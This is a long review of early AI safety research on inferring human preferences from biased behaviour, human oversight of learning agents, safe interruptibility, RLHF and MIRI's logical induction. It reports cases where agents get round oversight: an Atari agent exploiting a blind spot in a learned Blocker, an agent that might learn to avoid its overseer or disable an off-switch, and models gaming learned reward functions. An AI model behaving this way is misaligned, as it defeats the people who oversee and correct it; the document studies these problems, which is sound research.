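Suppose, for example, that a donut is worth 10, lunch at the café is worth 22, and k = 1 per minute. The nearer donut shop is 4 minutes away and the café is 8. After 4 minutes, the direct route to the café comes within a minute of the second donut shop. A detour that avoids the shop takes 9 minutes.

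At the start, the café is worth 22/9 ≈ 2.4 to Alice and the nearer donut is worth 10/5 = 2, so she sets off for the café. Four minutes later, a donut is worth 10/2 = 5 and the café is worth 22/5 = 4.4, so she buys the donut. Beth foresees that on Alice's route she would buy a donut after 5 minutes, which is worth only 10/6 ≈ 1.7 at the start. The detour is worth 22/10 = 2.2, so she takes it.

To infer preferences, Evans and colleagues ran the model in reverse. Each candidate explanation θ specifies the person's beliefs, utilities, k, α and type (naive, sophisticated or not impatient at all), and Bayes' rule scores it:

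P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

If a donut is worth 10, k = 1 and there is little noise, Alice's walk implies that the café is worth between 18 and 25 to her. Below 18 she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and above 25 she would have walked on to the café. If she were not impatient, no value would explain her walk, because she would have gone to the nearer shop if she preferred donuts and disliked extra walking, and reached the café if she preferred it.

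Noise is still a competing explanation. With α = 2, a naive Alice, who does not anticipate her own slips, takes the café route with probability 0.71 and then stops for a donut with probability 0.77, so she does both with probability of about 0.545. Someone choosing at random would do both with probability 0.25. If the two explanations start out equally likely, one such walk raises the probability of temptation to 0.545 / (0.545 + 0.25), or about 69 percent, and a second identical walk raises it to 83 percent.

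Ignorance complicates the inference further. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. An observer can't tell from one walk whether she was, but can infer that she probably likes noodles if she was confident the shop was open.

### How people judged the same walks

Evans had proposed to test the algorithms on real-world data and compare their inferences with people's judgements of their own preferences. The paper instead used an easier test, which asked online participants to interpret the behaviour of imaginary walkers and treated the participants' judgements as correct.

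In the first experiment, 120 participants learned that the walker knew the area and that she had chosen the café on two earlier walks. They then rated several explanations for Alice's or Beth's walk from 1 to 3, and gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and avoiding it. This was a fairly easy test because the earlier walks revealed her tastes and the researchers supplied the explanations.

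In the second experiment, participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. The model and the participants agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, but temptation ranked below ignorance (she did not know about the nearer donut shop) and plain preference (she liked the second shop better). The model rates these two higher because temptation explains Alice's walk only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, such as the 18 to 25 above.

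The third experiment was the closest to a real test of preference inference. Fifty participants saw someone choose donuts twice and the café once, and judged which she preferred. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54 percent of participants thought she did. Evans and colleagues called this a majority, with a 95 percent margin of error of 7 points, but that range includes an even split. If each participant gave one answer, 7 points is one standard error, and the correct margin is about 14. The closeness of 54 percent to 0.59 also means little, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability.

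The experiment does support a weaker claim. About half of the participants did not assume that she most wanted what she chose most often, whereas a model that does not account for temptation would infer that she preferred donuts.

### Procrastination, and an interactive textbook

The project's other listed paper, "Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents", appeared at a 2015 workshop and extended the same framework to more kinds of bad planning. Some of its agents plan by sampling a few possible futures, and others consider only immediate or near-term rewards. Kumar reports that in ordinary situations of this kind, an IRL program that assumes optimal behaviour can make arbitrarily large errors.

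One of the scenarios was procrastination. For example, suppose that writing a report costs someone 4 points of effort and earns her 7 points the next day, with k = 1 per day. Writing it today is worth −4 + 7/2 = −0.5, and writing it tomorrow is worth −4/2 + 7/3 ≈ 0.3. A naive person therefore plans to write it tomorrow, and tomorrow she makes the same plan again. An observer who treats every delay as a considered choice becomes more certain each day that she does not want the report written, although writing it would leave her 3 points better off.

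Evans and Stuhlmüller also wrote an online textbook, agentmodels.org, with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. It starts with single decisions and moves on to sequences of decisions, hidden information, reinforcement learning and biased agents. Its examples are written in WebPPL, a programming language in which the user describes how an agent makes choices and the software does the Bayesian inference. Readers can edit and run the code in their browser. The team hoped to attract people who knew mathematics and programming but not AI. Kumar cites only anecdotal evidence that such material draws people into AI safety.

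A University of Waterloo course page and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines' *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* page list the book as a resource. GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org*, a summary of the project's code repository generated automatically in June 2026, describes a site that is still maintained. WebPPL is no longer actively maintained, so the book runs on a fixed version from 2019. The book is still a good way to learn how these models work, but it is a poor base for new research software.

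### Why behaviour cannot separate values from biases

Evans's model could infer preferences because its designers had decided in advance which biases people might have. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They modelled a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, the rule that turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases.

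Suppose an observer knows exactly what a woman would do in every situation, and she always eats donuts rather than salad. Both of these descriptions fit:

- She values donuts at 10 and salad at 5, and always picks what she values more.
- She values donuts at 5 and salad at 10, and always picks what she values less.

More observations cannot help, because the two descriptions predict the same choices. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, since some planner ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour. The older ambiguity in IRL is less serious, because an observer who sees a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can work out her reward function up to changes of scale that don't affect her choices.

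A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second description, even though it seems silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes little more than two minus signs, so the silly description is about as simple as the sensible one.

Other absurd explanations may be simpler than the truth. One is that the woman wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she gets 1 point for whatever she does. Each needs only slightly more code than a description of her behaviour, and no explanation of that behaviour can be much shorter than the description. A realistic account needs much more detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

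The argument about minus signs holds for any ordinary programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjectured that the realistic account is longer, citing the intricacy of known biases and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple theory of human rationality.

People nevertheless infer each other's preferences every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they did not get from observation alone. Evans's model also makes such assumptions: that nobody tries to do badly, and that every bias comes from a short list. The theorem does not refute the model, but it means the model's conclusions are only as reliable as that list.

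Evidence other than behavior might help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, a player with a strong hand calls. She may want her opponent's money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same move either way, but an observer who could see her reasoning could tell what she wanted. The observer would first have to know what each part of that reasoning represented, which is hard to determine in a human brain.

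Asking people about their preferences is easier than inferring them from behaviour. Kumar describes a further project in which Evans, Stuhlmüller and David Krueger hoped to predict people's considered judgements from signals that take less effort to collect. But people's stated values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, as Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out, so an observer still has to decide which answers to trust.

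### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn people's biases instead of listing them. They tested their method on simulated people, basing the naive, sophisticated and myopic ones on Evans's models. The paper therefore used the project's work, though its funding came from elsewhere.

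The method trained a neural network to imitate a person's planning. The network took a map and a set of rewards as input and produced moves. The program then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards until the network's moves matched the person's. To avoid the reversed explanation, one version first trained the network on tasks where the rewards were known, and the other started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, on the assumption that people are close to optimal.

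The team tested this on 14 × 14 grids with 12 kinds of simulated people, some of whom were careless as well as biased. A robot that acted on the inferred rewards earned an average of 90 percent of the maximum when some rewards were known, and 86 percent when the network started from the assumption of perfect planning. Learning the biases helped, since the robot earned only 67 percent with a network that always assumed perfect planning and 80 percent with one that always assumed noisy choice.

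Shah and colleagues still concluded that the inaccuracy of neural-network planning outweighed the benefit. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planning calculation led to 98 percent of the maximum reward, about 10 percentage points more than the learned planners. Their full results are more favorable to learning than this suggests. The exact calculation assumes almost perfect choices, and with some careless people it earned only 9 percent, which lowered its average over all 12 kinds of people to 72 percent.

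The results also contain a striking illustration of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. These figures are for people who planned perfectly:

| Method | Share of maximum reward earned | Share of moves predicted on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning calculation | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner, starting from perfect planning | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, no starting assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

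Of the three methods, the network with no starting assumption predicted behaviour best but learned almost nothing about what people wanted. A developer who chose by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the method that was worst at learning preferences. The prediction scores are rough, though, because several moves are often equally good on these grids.

A bias can even be useful to an observer who knows about it. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two prizes she prefers, so an observer cannot infer her preference from her behaviour. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize she likes more.

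### When the model is slightly wrong

No practical model of human behaviour is exactly right, so the size of the resulting error matters. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identified which kinds of mistake each standard model can tolerate. It cited Evans's work as an attempt to reduce such mistakes by adding detail by hand. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), found that a very mild mistake in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward function.

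Under the noisy-choice rule, a change in someone's behaviour that an observer would barely notice can greatly change the inferred preference. With α = 1, the difference in utility between two options equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If someone takes the worse option once in 1,000 times, the inferred difference is about 6.9. At once in 10,000 times, it is 9.2, and it grows without limit as the frequency approaches zero.

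Some errors are harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, notes that a wrong value for α only rescales the rewards. If the observer assumes 1 when the truth is 2, every utility comes out twice as large and the ranking stays the same. The paper also allows for a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal, and finds that the learned reward then works about as well in new situations as the person's own behaviour. This result holds only if the person's behaviour in every environment fits one set of rewards close to the true ones. Alice does not obviously meet that condition, because unless impatience is taken into account, no single set of values explains why she set out for the café and then stopped for a donut.

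Recent work mostly makes the model of the person more flexible in specific ways. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns from examples how behaviour relates to reward, and can handle behaviour that is bad in arbitrary ways. But it needs training examples whose reward is already known, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that observation alone cannot supply these. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) keeps the noisy-choice model but sets reliability separately for a person's initial demonstrations and for those she gives in response to a specific request, since she may pay attention to different things in each.

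People may also choose badly because they are still learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues modelled one learner whose average shortfall from the best strategy shrinks towards zero, and another whose choices gradually settle into the noisy-choice rule. They proved that some inference methods have guarantees in these settings and that others cannot. Economists have a parallel tradition, dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two to infer beliefs as well as preferences.

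Little of this depends on Evans's particular equations. The noisy-choice rule predates his project, so its continued use is not evidence of the grant's influence. But the problem he worked on has become more important, because developers commonly use the same rule to turn people's comparisons of a language model's answers into a reward function. If A and B are two answers with rewards r_A and r_B, the rule gives the probability that a person prefers A as exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). If people consistently favour convincing falsehoods, the inferred reward function will reward those falsehoods as if people valued them, and more comparisons from the same people would only reinforce this error.

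## Human oversight and feedback for learning agents

A machine that can predict what a person would say about the decision at hand can follow her wishes without working out her whole reward function. Paul Christiano, then a PhD student at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study this idea in a project titled "Counterfactual Human Oversight". In his proposal, he sought a middle way between having a person approve every action, which becomes more limiting and expensive as machines improve, and letting a machine pursue a possibly wrong goal without oversight.

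### Consulting a person once in 100,000 decisions

Christiano described the mechanism in *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post on the website Arbital. Suppose a system that trades for a pension fund is about to buy a bond. It first decides at random whether to consult the fund manager, with a probability of, say, 0.001 percent. When it doesn't consult the manager, which is almost always, it predicts what the manager would have said if consulted, perhaps that the bond is likely to be frozen and the system should not buy it. The system then acts on that prediction.

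If the draw is positive, the system still acts on its prediction, but the manager also reviews the case. The system learns from her answer, which can arrive long after the trade. Out of a million decisions a day, she would review about ten, so she could spend an hour on each.

The proposal described two problems with its own approach. The system may predict the operator's answer wrongly, and some tasks may be too complex for her to judge without help, which would make even a perfect prediction of little use.

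Christiano gave a partial answer to the first problem in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, another Arbital post. He pointed out that the reviewed decisions are a random sample of the real ones. If the system cannot tell which decisions will be reviewed, there can be no noticeable distribution shift between the cases it learns from and the cases it handles alone, so a system that does well on the reviewed cases must also do well on the rest.

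This guarantee is strong for average performance but weak for rare disasters, so random sampling suits systems whose mistakes are frequent and minor. If one decision in a million is disastrous, the fund makes about one disastrous decision a day. The manager has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reviewing each one, so on average she would see her first after about 270 years.

To address the second problem, Christiano wanted machines to help with reviewing. Davey (2016), in *Supervising AI Growth*, gives the example of a phone that interrupts its owner during a call. The owner is annoyed, but a machine that can assess the consequences better may correctly judge that the interruption was worth it. Christiano proposed that a system people already trust should do most of the work of evaluating a more capable one, which people would then use to evaluate a third. He worried that the chain might drift away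 from human values, as a large organisation can when its work is too complex for any one member to understand.

It is hard to find anything the grant itself produced on this subject. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists three courses at the SPARC summer school as the grant's results, two of them on cryptography and interactive proof systems. The Arbital posts don't mention the grant. The idea survived, partly under another name. A later forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, treats it as a special case of the "counterfactual oracle" and says the different names make the connection hard to see.

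### Blocking every catastrophe

Where a single mistake is unacceptable, someone has to check every action. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could do this for a few hours and then hand the job to a program. The paper acknowledges support from Future of Life Institute grant 2015-144846 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for all four authors, including Owain Evans.

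The experiment used three Atari games, and the researchers defined one outcome in each as catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*. All three can be avoided at the last moment, so the overseer did not need to be good at the games.

One researcher watched every frame as a learning agent played a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, he blocked it, a safe action replaced it, and the agent lost points. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate his decisions. The researchers set it to block too much rather than too little, and it supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed.

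Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, and the agents still learned to play well. It reduced but did not eliminate deaths in *Road Runner*, where the rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

Another group of agents lost a large number of points for each catastrophe, but without blocking they continued to cause some catastrophes. In *Pong* the likely reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. Agents that had stopped learning and always took the action they gave the highest probability attempted no catastrophes.

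The *Road Runner* agent could also gain by getting around the Blocker, because dying at the right moment let it repeat the first level, where points were easier to earn. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right-hand corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had probably not learned to recognise danger there. The agent explored only at random, but that was enough for it to find and exploit this modest error. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

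Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time required as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For *Pong*, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 is about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with such an agent, the same calculation gives about 110 days. A safer agent therefore takes longer to supervise, because the overseer has to wait for mistakes to learn from. The researchers concluded that their version of the method would not scale to more complex environments, and suggested agents that seek out catastrophes early or overseers who watch only unfamiliar situations.

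*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) credits the method with training agents without a single catastrophe, but this was true in only two of the three games. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) still cites the experiment, and robotics research still uses a similar division of labour. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to take over from a robot, what to do instead and when to return control, while a person remains as a last safeguard. But robotics also has an older tradition of learning from human corrections, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the Atari experiment influenced this work.

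### Interruptions that do not bias learning

In the Atari experiment, the agent lost points whenever the overseer stepped in. This penalty can teach it to avoid the dangerous action, as intended, but a more capable agent might learn to avoid the overseer instead. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, examines how an agent can learn as if nobody had interrupted it. The paper is listed as an output of the grant round, and Nick Bostrom, who led Armstrong's institute, held the round's policy-centre grant.

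Their formal model treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour. If π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is what the operator makes it do, the probability of action a after history h is

θ_t I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h)

The function I(h), between 0 and 1, describes when the operator wants to interrupt, and θ_t is the probability that the interruption takes effect at time t. The designer lets θ_t rise towards 1. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, its own policy approaches the best policy for a world without them. This means that V*(h) − V^π(h) must tend to 0 along the histories the agent experiences, where both values assume that no further interruptions occur.

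Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that both estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, they move the estimate towards these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the best available next action
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), using the next action the agent actually takes

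Suppose a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for 4 points, or go into the yard for 0 points and then carry in a delivery for 10. On 70 percent of its trips it rains, and the operator makes it come back empty-handed for 0. With γ = 1, the two algorithms learn different things:

| | Value of going outside | What the robot learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | Go outside |
| Sarsa | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 | Stay indoors |
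| Sarsa with the change below | 10 | Go outside |

The interruption doesn't affect Q-learning because its target depends on the best action in the yard, whatever the robot was made to do there. Sarsa counts the forced return as the robot's own behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by replacing the operator's imposed action in the target with one drawn from the robot's own policy. Sarsa's estimate then approaches 10, apart from the effect of the robot's occasional exploratory moves, which fades with time.

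The robot also has to keep trying things. If the operator always stopped it in the yard, it would never learn what a delivery is worth. One solution in the paper is to set θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, θ reaches 0.99 after 10,000 visits, but about 200 of those visits will have been uninterrupted, and that number keeps growing without limit.

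The proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the actions an operator most wants to stop. That assumption is poorly suited to a dangerous machine. The proof also covers only long-run behavior, not how a robot will behave in its first month.

The method also requires the robot to record the operator's intervention as a different action of its own. If the robot instead records that it tried to carry the delivery and was switched off, even Q-learning will lower its estimate of the delivery's value. In the example, Sarsa was right to prefer sorting, because trips outside earn 3 points on average once interruptions are counted, while sorting earns 4. A safely interruptible robot gives up the extra point because it acts as though the operator will not step in. For the same reason, it would not prepare for a shutdown scheduled every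 night, a case that Orseau and Armstrong left for future work.

The result is also weaker than that of the off-switch game, in which a robot has a positive reason to leave the switch alone. A safely interruptible agent only lacks a learned reason to disable it, so Q-learning would still favour cutting the wire to the button if that happened to save a little time. The definition was still precise enough for others to test, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, includes one for safe interruptibility.

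### Programs inferred from helpful examples

Long Ouyang's project was about people who show a machine what they want by giving it a few examples, instead of blocking or interrupting actions they don't want. The Future of Life Institute recommended $99,750 for his work on program synthesis, in which software writes a program to fit a description or some sample inputs and outputs.

The proposal described synthesizers as "truthful rather than helpful". A synthesizer asked for a word that starts with the letter A might return just "a". People read more into a request because they assume the speaker chose her words or examples for a reason. Linguists call the study of such inferences pragmatics. Ouyang wanted the synthesizer to make them too, using a built-in model of how the user chooses words or examples.

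For example, suppose a user wants a program that accepts either *only numbers* or *any input*, and the synthesizer considers both equally likely. She can show it one example, "7" or "dog", and she shows "7".

Both programs accept "7", so a literal synthesizer gives each a probability of 50 percent. A better one takes into account that a user who wanted *anything* might have shown "dog" instead. If she picked between the two at random, the probability of *numbers only* is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67 percent. If she chose with the literal synthesizer in mind, she would favour "dog", which would give it a 100 percent chance of choosing the right program, over "7", which would give it 50 percent. Choosing in proportion to those chances, she would show "7" only a third of the time, and the probability of *numbers only* rises to 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75 percent. This layering, in which the machine reasons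 about a user who reasons about the machine, is the "recursive Bayesian inference" in the project's title. The robot in Russell's cooperative game learns from a deliberate teacher in the same way.

The Future of Life Institute's web page lists no publications by Ouyang, though its 2017 annual report credits him with later work. *Pedagogical Learning*, a 2017 preprint by Ouyang and the psychologist Michael Frank, closely matches the proposal. They asked people to teach regular expressions (short patterns for matching text) by giving example strings. The teachers' examples came in informative clusters, and in a proof of concept, a learner that modeled this teaching did better. This result supports the project's premise but is far from a tool that lets people without training write programs.

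### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Both Christiano and Ouyang are much better known for their later work at OpenAI. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents without giving them a reward function. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network learns a reward function that predicts these choices, and the agent learns to earn the predicted reward. These steps run at the same time, so people keep comparing new behaviour as the agent learns.

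The method predicts which clip a person will prefer by applying the noisy-choice rule to each clip's total predicted reward. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so the predicted chance that someone will prefer the better clip never exceeds 95 percent.

With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips without anyone having to define a backflip, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

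The 2017 paper probably did not result from Christiano's grant, although it appeared less than two years after the projects began and its subject is close to his proposal. It lists his affiliation as OpenAI, where, according to Filan (2021), he went after finishing his doctorate in 2017. The acknowledgements thank OpenAI and DeepMind for their support and Owain Evans for reading a draft, but do not mention the Future of Life Institute.

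In counterfactual oversight, a person reviews a random sample of decisions and can spend hours on each. The 2017 method instead shows people the clips for which the predictions of several copies of the reward network differ most, and they answered in three to five seconds. Davey reports that Christiano was thinking about choosing informative cases in 2016. In the 2017 experiments, however, choosing clips this way made performance worse on some tasks.

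Both methods rely on feedback that continues while the system learns. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, one *Pong* agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. Counterfactual oversight was meant to prevent this kind of distribution shift. The work is best described as follow-on research by a grantee, with some shared ideas but no stated funding. Christiano and colleagues also described their method as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework from Russell's project, but the algorithm does not depend on that framework.

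*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and co-authors including Christiano, introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a model trained to continue text, and trained it to imitate answers written by people. It then trained a reward network on people's rankings of the model's answers, and used reinforcement learning to train the model to give answers that the network scored highly. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

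InstructGPT clearly used the 2017 method, which supplied the learned reward it was trained on. It did not use Ouyang's synthesizer. His grant project and InstructGPT were both meant to infer what users mean from what they say, but InstructGPT learns this from ratings and has no explicit model of why users chose their words. InstructGPT is later work by Ouyang, and there is no evidence that the grant paid for any of it.

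In 2026, training on human feedback is still a standard part of making a language model useful to the public, but it is one stage among several. Developers also use ratings from other models, and methods that learn directly from comparisons without a separate reward network. For mathematics and programming, they can use software to check answers and reward the correct ones.

Christiano's two problems apply to all of these in some form. A reward network predicts human judgement, and a model trained hard against it can find answers that score well but that people would reject, much as the *Road Runner* agent found the corner its Blocker had missed. Ratings from other models are close to what Christiano proposed for tasks that people cannot judge alone. They also carry the risk he described, because errors in the first evaluator can pass to every system it helps to train.

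## Logic, self-reference and limited optimization at MIRI

An AI system that approves its own successor has to decide how far to trust the successor's reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, was working on this question before 2015 as part of agent foundations, its name for the mathematical study of idealized reasoning and decision-making. Its project, led by Benja Fallenstein, received $250,000. Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge, received $36,750 for a linked project on software for agents that reason about their successors. MIRI also handled a grant for AI Impacts, a forecasting project.

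MIRI's proposal on the Future of Life Institute page compared the work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the equation for ideal rocket flight in 1903, long before anyone could reach space. The main aims were better toy models of agents that let their programmers correct them, a theory of agents that are part of the world they act in (*embedded* agents), and ways for agents to cooperate flexibly. MIRI also hoped to make a start on ontology identification, which means finding what a goal refers to in a world model built from different concepts. For example, a machine told to protect chairs might have a model that contains only atoms.

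The results did not follow this plan closely. The third aim led to a substantial theorem by Andrew Critch. The second led to a solution to an old problem in game theory and, more loosely, to logical induction, a theory of uncertainty about mathematics that the proposal's summary does not mention. On correctable agents, FLI's page lists a forum post by MIRI's Jessica Taylor and a paper on safe interruption by Orseau and Armstrong, which came from Google DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute. Nothing on the list has ontology identification in its title. Taylor also wrote a paper on the quantilizer, a cautious kind of optimizer that the summary does not mention. Research in pure theory often departs from its original aims, but the aim closest to practical safety seems to have got the least from MIRI's project.

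### Probabilities for unproved statements

Someone who knows exactly how to calculate π can still be unsure whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. To find out, she needs to calculate rather than observe the world. Until she does, it seems reasonable to put the chance at about 10 percent.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow a reasoner to be uncertain about a digit she could calculate. By its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a mathematical truth follows from any statement. A reasoner who obeys these laws must therefore be as sure about the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

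Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replaced this law with a weaker standard based on a stock market. FLI lists the paper under a longer title. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70 percent. Every day three things happen:

- A slow process of deduction adds to the list of proved theorems. On day n, the list might contain everything provable in n characters or fewer.
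- The reasoner sets a price for every sentence.
- Traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell shares at those prices.

One of the paper's examples is a trader who knows some arithmetic and doubts the market's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes:

| Sentence | Price | Order | Cash paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | $0.90 | Buy 4 | $3.60 |
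| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | $0.05 | Sell 3 | −$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | $0.98 | Sell 1 | −$0.98 |
| **Total** | | | **$2.47** |

If the conjecture is true, the trader collects $4, owes $1 to whoever bought the Goldbach share, and makes a profit of $0.53. If it is false, the profit is $1.53.

A reasoner can afford to lose a little money this way while it learns. The *logical induction criterion* rules out only unlimited losses. A trader *exploits* the market if the set of possible values of its holdings

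{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, W is any world still possible on day n }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. Tᵢ is the trade on day i, and W is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that fits the theorems proved so far. A market meets the criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, where "efficient" means that the time the trader needs to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

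For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. Every share is then certain to be worth $1, so the trader is $50 ahead by day 100 and $500 ahead by day 1,000, and the market fails the criterion.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose neither A nor B is provable but "A or B" is. A trader who buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 of B at 30 cents pays $5. Once "A or B" has been proved, those shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. The reasoner therefore has to keep the prices of related sentences consistent even if it never learns which of them are true.

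### What the criterion implies

The paper proves most of its theorems by showing that an efficient trader could make unlimited money if the prices lacked some good property.

Convergence is the simplest case. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. Every price must therefore converge. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and contradictions at $0.

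Calibration means statements priced at 30 cents are true about 30 percent of the time. If 80 percent of them were true, a trader could buy them all and gain 50 cents a share on average. Similarly, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large n if no efficient program can predict the digits.

The reasoner also learns patterns faster than it can prove them. Garrabrant and colleagues compared it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof. Formally, if an efficient program generates an endless sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if finding a proof would take until long after day n.

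Self-trust takes more care, because a sentence can refer to its own price. An example is "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". At 49 cents it is true, so traders should buy it, and at 50 cents it is false, so they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance the market. The framework requires their orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between, so the reasoner can always find stable prices.

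With this restriction, a logical inductor (a reasoner that meets the criterion) learns its own current probabilities and trusts its future probabilities more than its present ones. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability of at least 70 percent, it now gives the sentence at least 70 percent under that supposition. It also comes to trust the axioms behind its list of theorems through experience rather than proof.

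One algorithm that meets the criterion goes through a list of all efficient traders, combines more of them each day into one large trader, and looks for prices at which that trader has no reason to trade. Garrabrant and colleagues called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computation and has no way of choosing which questions to work on. Its guarantees apply to the long run, and the paper sets no useful limit on how long that may be. The team collected 17 desirable properties and claimed that the algorithm has 12 of them. No computable method could have all 17, because some contradict each other.

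Two earlier papers on FLI's list, also by Garrabrant and colleagues, each handled one part of the problem, such as learning from questions whose answers may take arbitrarily long to arrive. The full theory largely superseded both. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, later presented a short version of the theory.

Researchers still build on logical induction. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and restates the algorithm as a prediction market, as a starting point for bets on claims that no one can settle. The paper depends on the original work enough that it would have to change without it. Both works are theoretical, and no practical system runs the algorithm or plausibly could.

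### Why an agent cannot vouch for its successor

A logical inductor can only give its own reasoning a high probability of being right. MIRI had also studied agents that follow a stricter standard and act only when they can prove that an action is safe. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, makes it hard for these agents to trust their own reasoning.

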